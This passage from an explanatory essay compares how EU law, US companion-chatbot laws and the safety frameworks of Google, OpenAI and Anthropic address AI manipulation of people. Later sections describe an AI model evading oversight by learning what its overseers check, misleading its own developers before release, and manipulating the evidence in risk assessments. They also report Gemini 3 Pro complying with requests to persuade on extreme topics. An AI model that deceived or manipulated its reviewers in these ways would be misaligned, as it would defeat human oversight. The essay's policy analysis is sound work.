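Three other bans apply to the inference itself, and none of them requires proof of harm. The Act forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. It forbids using biometric data, such as a face or voice, to work out an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also forbids predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. (Taylor's formula would be legal, since it predicts which crimes the police will solve.)

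A school that used cameras to estimate whether pupils were angry or amused would therefore break the law even if no one acted on the estimates. But the European Commission, in its guidelines on the bans, interprets the emotion rule as covering only inferences from biometric data. An employer may not use software that infers frustration from employees' faces, but the rule does not stop an office chatbot from inferring frustration from what they write. Language models learn about their users mainly from text, so the strictest rules on inference do not cover most of the user modelling that chatbots do.

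Emotion recognition in other places, such as shops, is legal but counts as high-risk, so it carries duties such as risk management and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the start of those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Data protection law covers some of what the Act leaves out. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, interests or behaviour. A company needs a legal basis to profile people, and the regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. But a company with a valid basis can let its chatbot build a detailed profile of a user.

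### Companions and copies of real people

The Omnibus also added two bans to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that they cover AI systems that produce sexual deepfakes of real people or child sexual abuse material. The deepfake ban limits simulating a person, since labelling the result as artificial doesn't make it legal. But it protects only how a person looks and sounds, so it would not apply to a company that built a digital twin from somebody's emails and used it to predict her answers, though data protection law might.

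Laws on companion chatbots have relied more on warnings. New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines an AI companion partly by its model of the user, since a system qualifies only if it retains information about past conversations and the user's preferences to personalise its replies. The law does not limit what the system can retain. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, also relies on reminders and crisis procedures, with extra protection for children. Neither law prohibits a companion from learning which messages keep a lonely user talking.

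### The EU's code for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers of these models must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Providers must keep reducing and reassessing any unacceptable risk until all the risks are acceptable.

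*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets may be large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, perhaps including an official who approves a city's rail network.

The code goes further than Article 5 because it requires a company to consider what its model could enable before anyone suffers harm. The company can choose how to reduce the risk, for example by filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests or monitoring how people use it. The code allows a model to have detailed knowledge of human weaknesses if its safeguards are good enough.

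### How the companies classify manipulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed the code in 2025, but they treat manipulation very differently in their own safety policies.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional severe harm compared with a world without generative AI. Google would release such a model to the public only after making a documented case that the safeguards were adequate. It recommends only moderate security against theft of the model, because it expects the harm to develop fairly slowly and society to be able to defend itself. Google also describes the threshold as exploratory.

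Google classifies this risk as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. The safeguards are mandatory only for external release, so the threshold gives little protection to employees who review a model's work inside the company. A separate level, for stealth and situational awareness, is closer to Kumar and Garrabrant's concern. A model reaches this level if it can use details of its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Those details could include what its overseers tend to check. Google's assessments at this level also cover risky internal uses.

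OpenAI tracked persuasion as a potentially catastrophic risk until April 2025, when it dropped the category from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and now handles it through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

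Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this change. The evidence on whether persuasion is irreversible is mixed. In the 2026 experiments that compared AI with canvassers and competitive debaters, most of the AI's effect on opinions had disappeared when researchers checked five to ten months later, which supports OpenAI's decision. But an election result stands even if voters later change their minds.

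Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

Anthropic deals with legal requirements in another document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced that framework in December 2025, its summary of the risks covered did not mention manipulation, but the summary it published in July 2026 does. The EU's code may explain the addition, since it requires signatories to assess manipulation whatever their own policies cover.

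### Testing a model against a threshold

Google applied its threshold to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, using some of the human experiments that Akbulut and colleagues later described in full. Participants rated their belief about a topic from 0 to 100 before and after they exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model or read the one-sided information cards. To see whether participants would act on their new opinion, the researchers also asked them to make one commitment in principle and one involving money.

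Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model influenced people more than the cards did, but not significantly more than earlier models did. The model did not reach the alert threshold, which is set below the dangerous level to give early warning.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in how far models move people's beliefs. Suppose a test can detect only differences of three points or more, and each new model moves beliefs two points further than the last. After five releases, the newest model moves them ten points further than the original, although no model differed significantly from the one before it. An alert threshold guards against this, but Google may move the threshold if it judges that a model is still far from the critical level.

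The experiments also had to be harmless, because manipulating participants into a seriously bad decision would be unethical. Google therefore has to estimate the risk of severe harm from small commitments made by paid volunteers. The researchers also varied only the model's instructions and not its knowledge of the participants, so the test cannot show how much a better human model would add to its ability to manipulate people.

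Passing such a test is weak evidence of how a model will behave. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with the extreme requests, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request without being tricked. Google, the only one of the three companies with a dedicated manipulation threshold, thus had the most compliant model. Its threshold concerns how much influence a model can have, whereas FAR.AI measured whether a model would try to persuade. Still, the result suggests that ordinary training in what to refuse can matter more to the public than a threshold no model has reached.

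### Rules on use and dangerous abilities

Rules on how an AI system uses what it infers about people have a clear advantage over limits on what it may infer. To explain something well, a chatbot may need to recognise that a user is confused, but it could use the same inference to mislead her. A ban on manipulation would still allow the helpful use, while a ban on the inference would prevent both.

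Such rules work only if someone notices a violation. Participants in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, and an official who never learns that a deadline was invented has no reason to complain. Under the AI Act, a company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €700 million. If regulators caught one violation in 50, the expected fine would be at most €14 million. Ignoring damage to the company's reputation, a deceptive feature that earned more than this could still be profitable.

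The law is less suited to the situation Kumar and Garrabrant described, where developers must decide whether to trust a transit system before they use it on a real city. The AI Act mostly exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so a system that misled its own developers at this stage would not normally violate Article 5. Although a fine gives the company a reason to be careful, it does not give a system with its own aims a reason to be honest. The company would still have to find the problem by testing the system, and the reviewers might be the people the system had learned to mislead.

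Anthropic's policy addresses this problem more directly than the law does. It warns that AI systems may one day do much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, and may also be very good at deception and hiding evidence. In that case, it recommends that developers apply very high standards of proof and consider whether an AI has manipulated the key evidence. This is one of the policy's industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.
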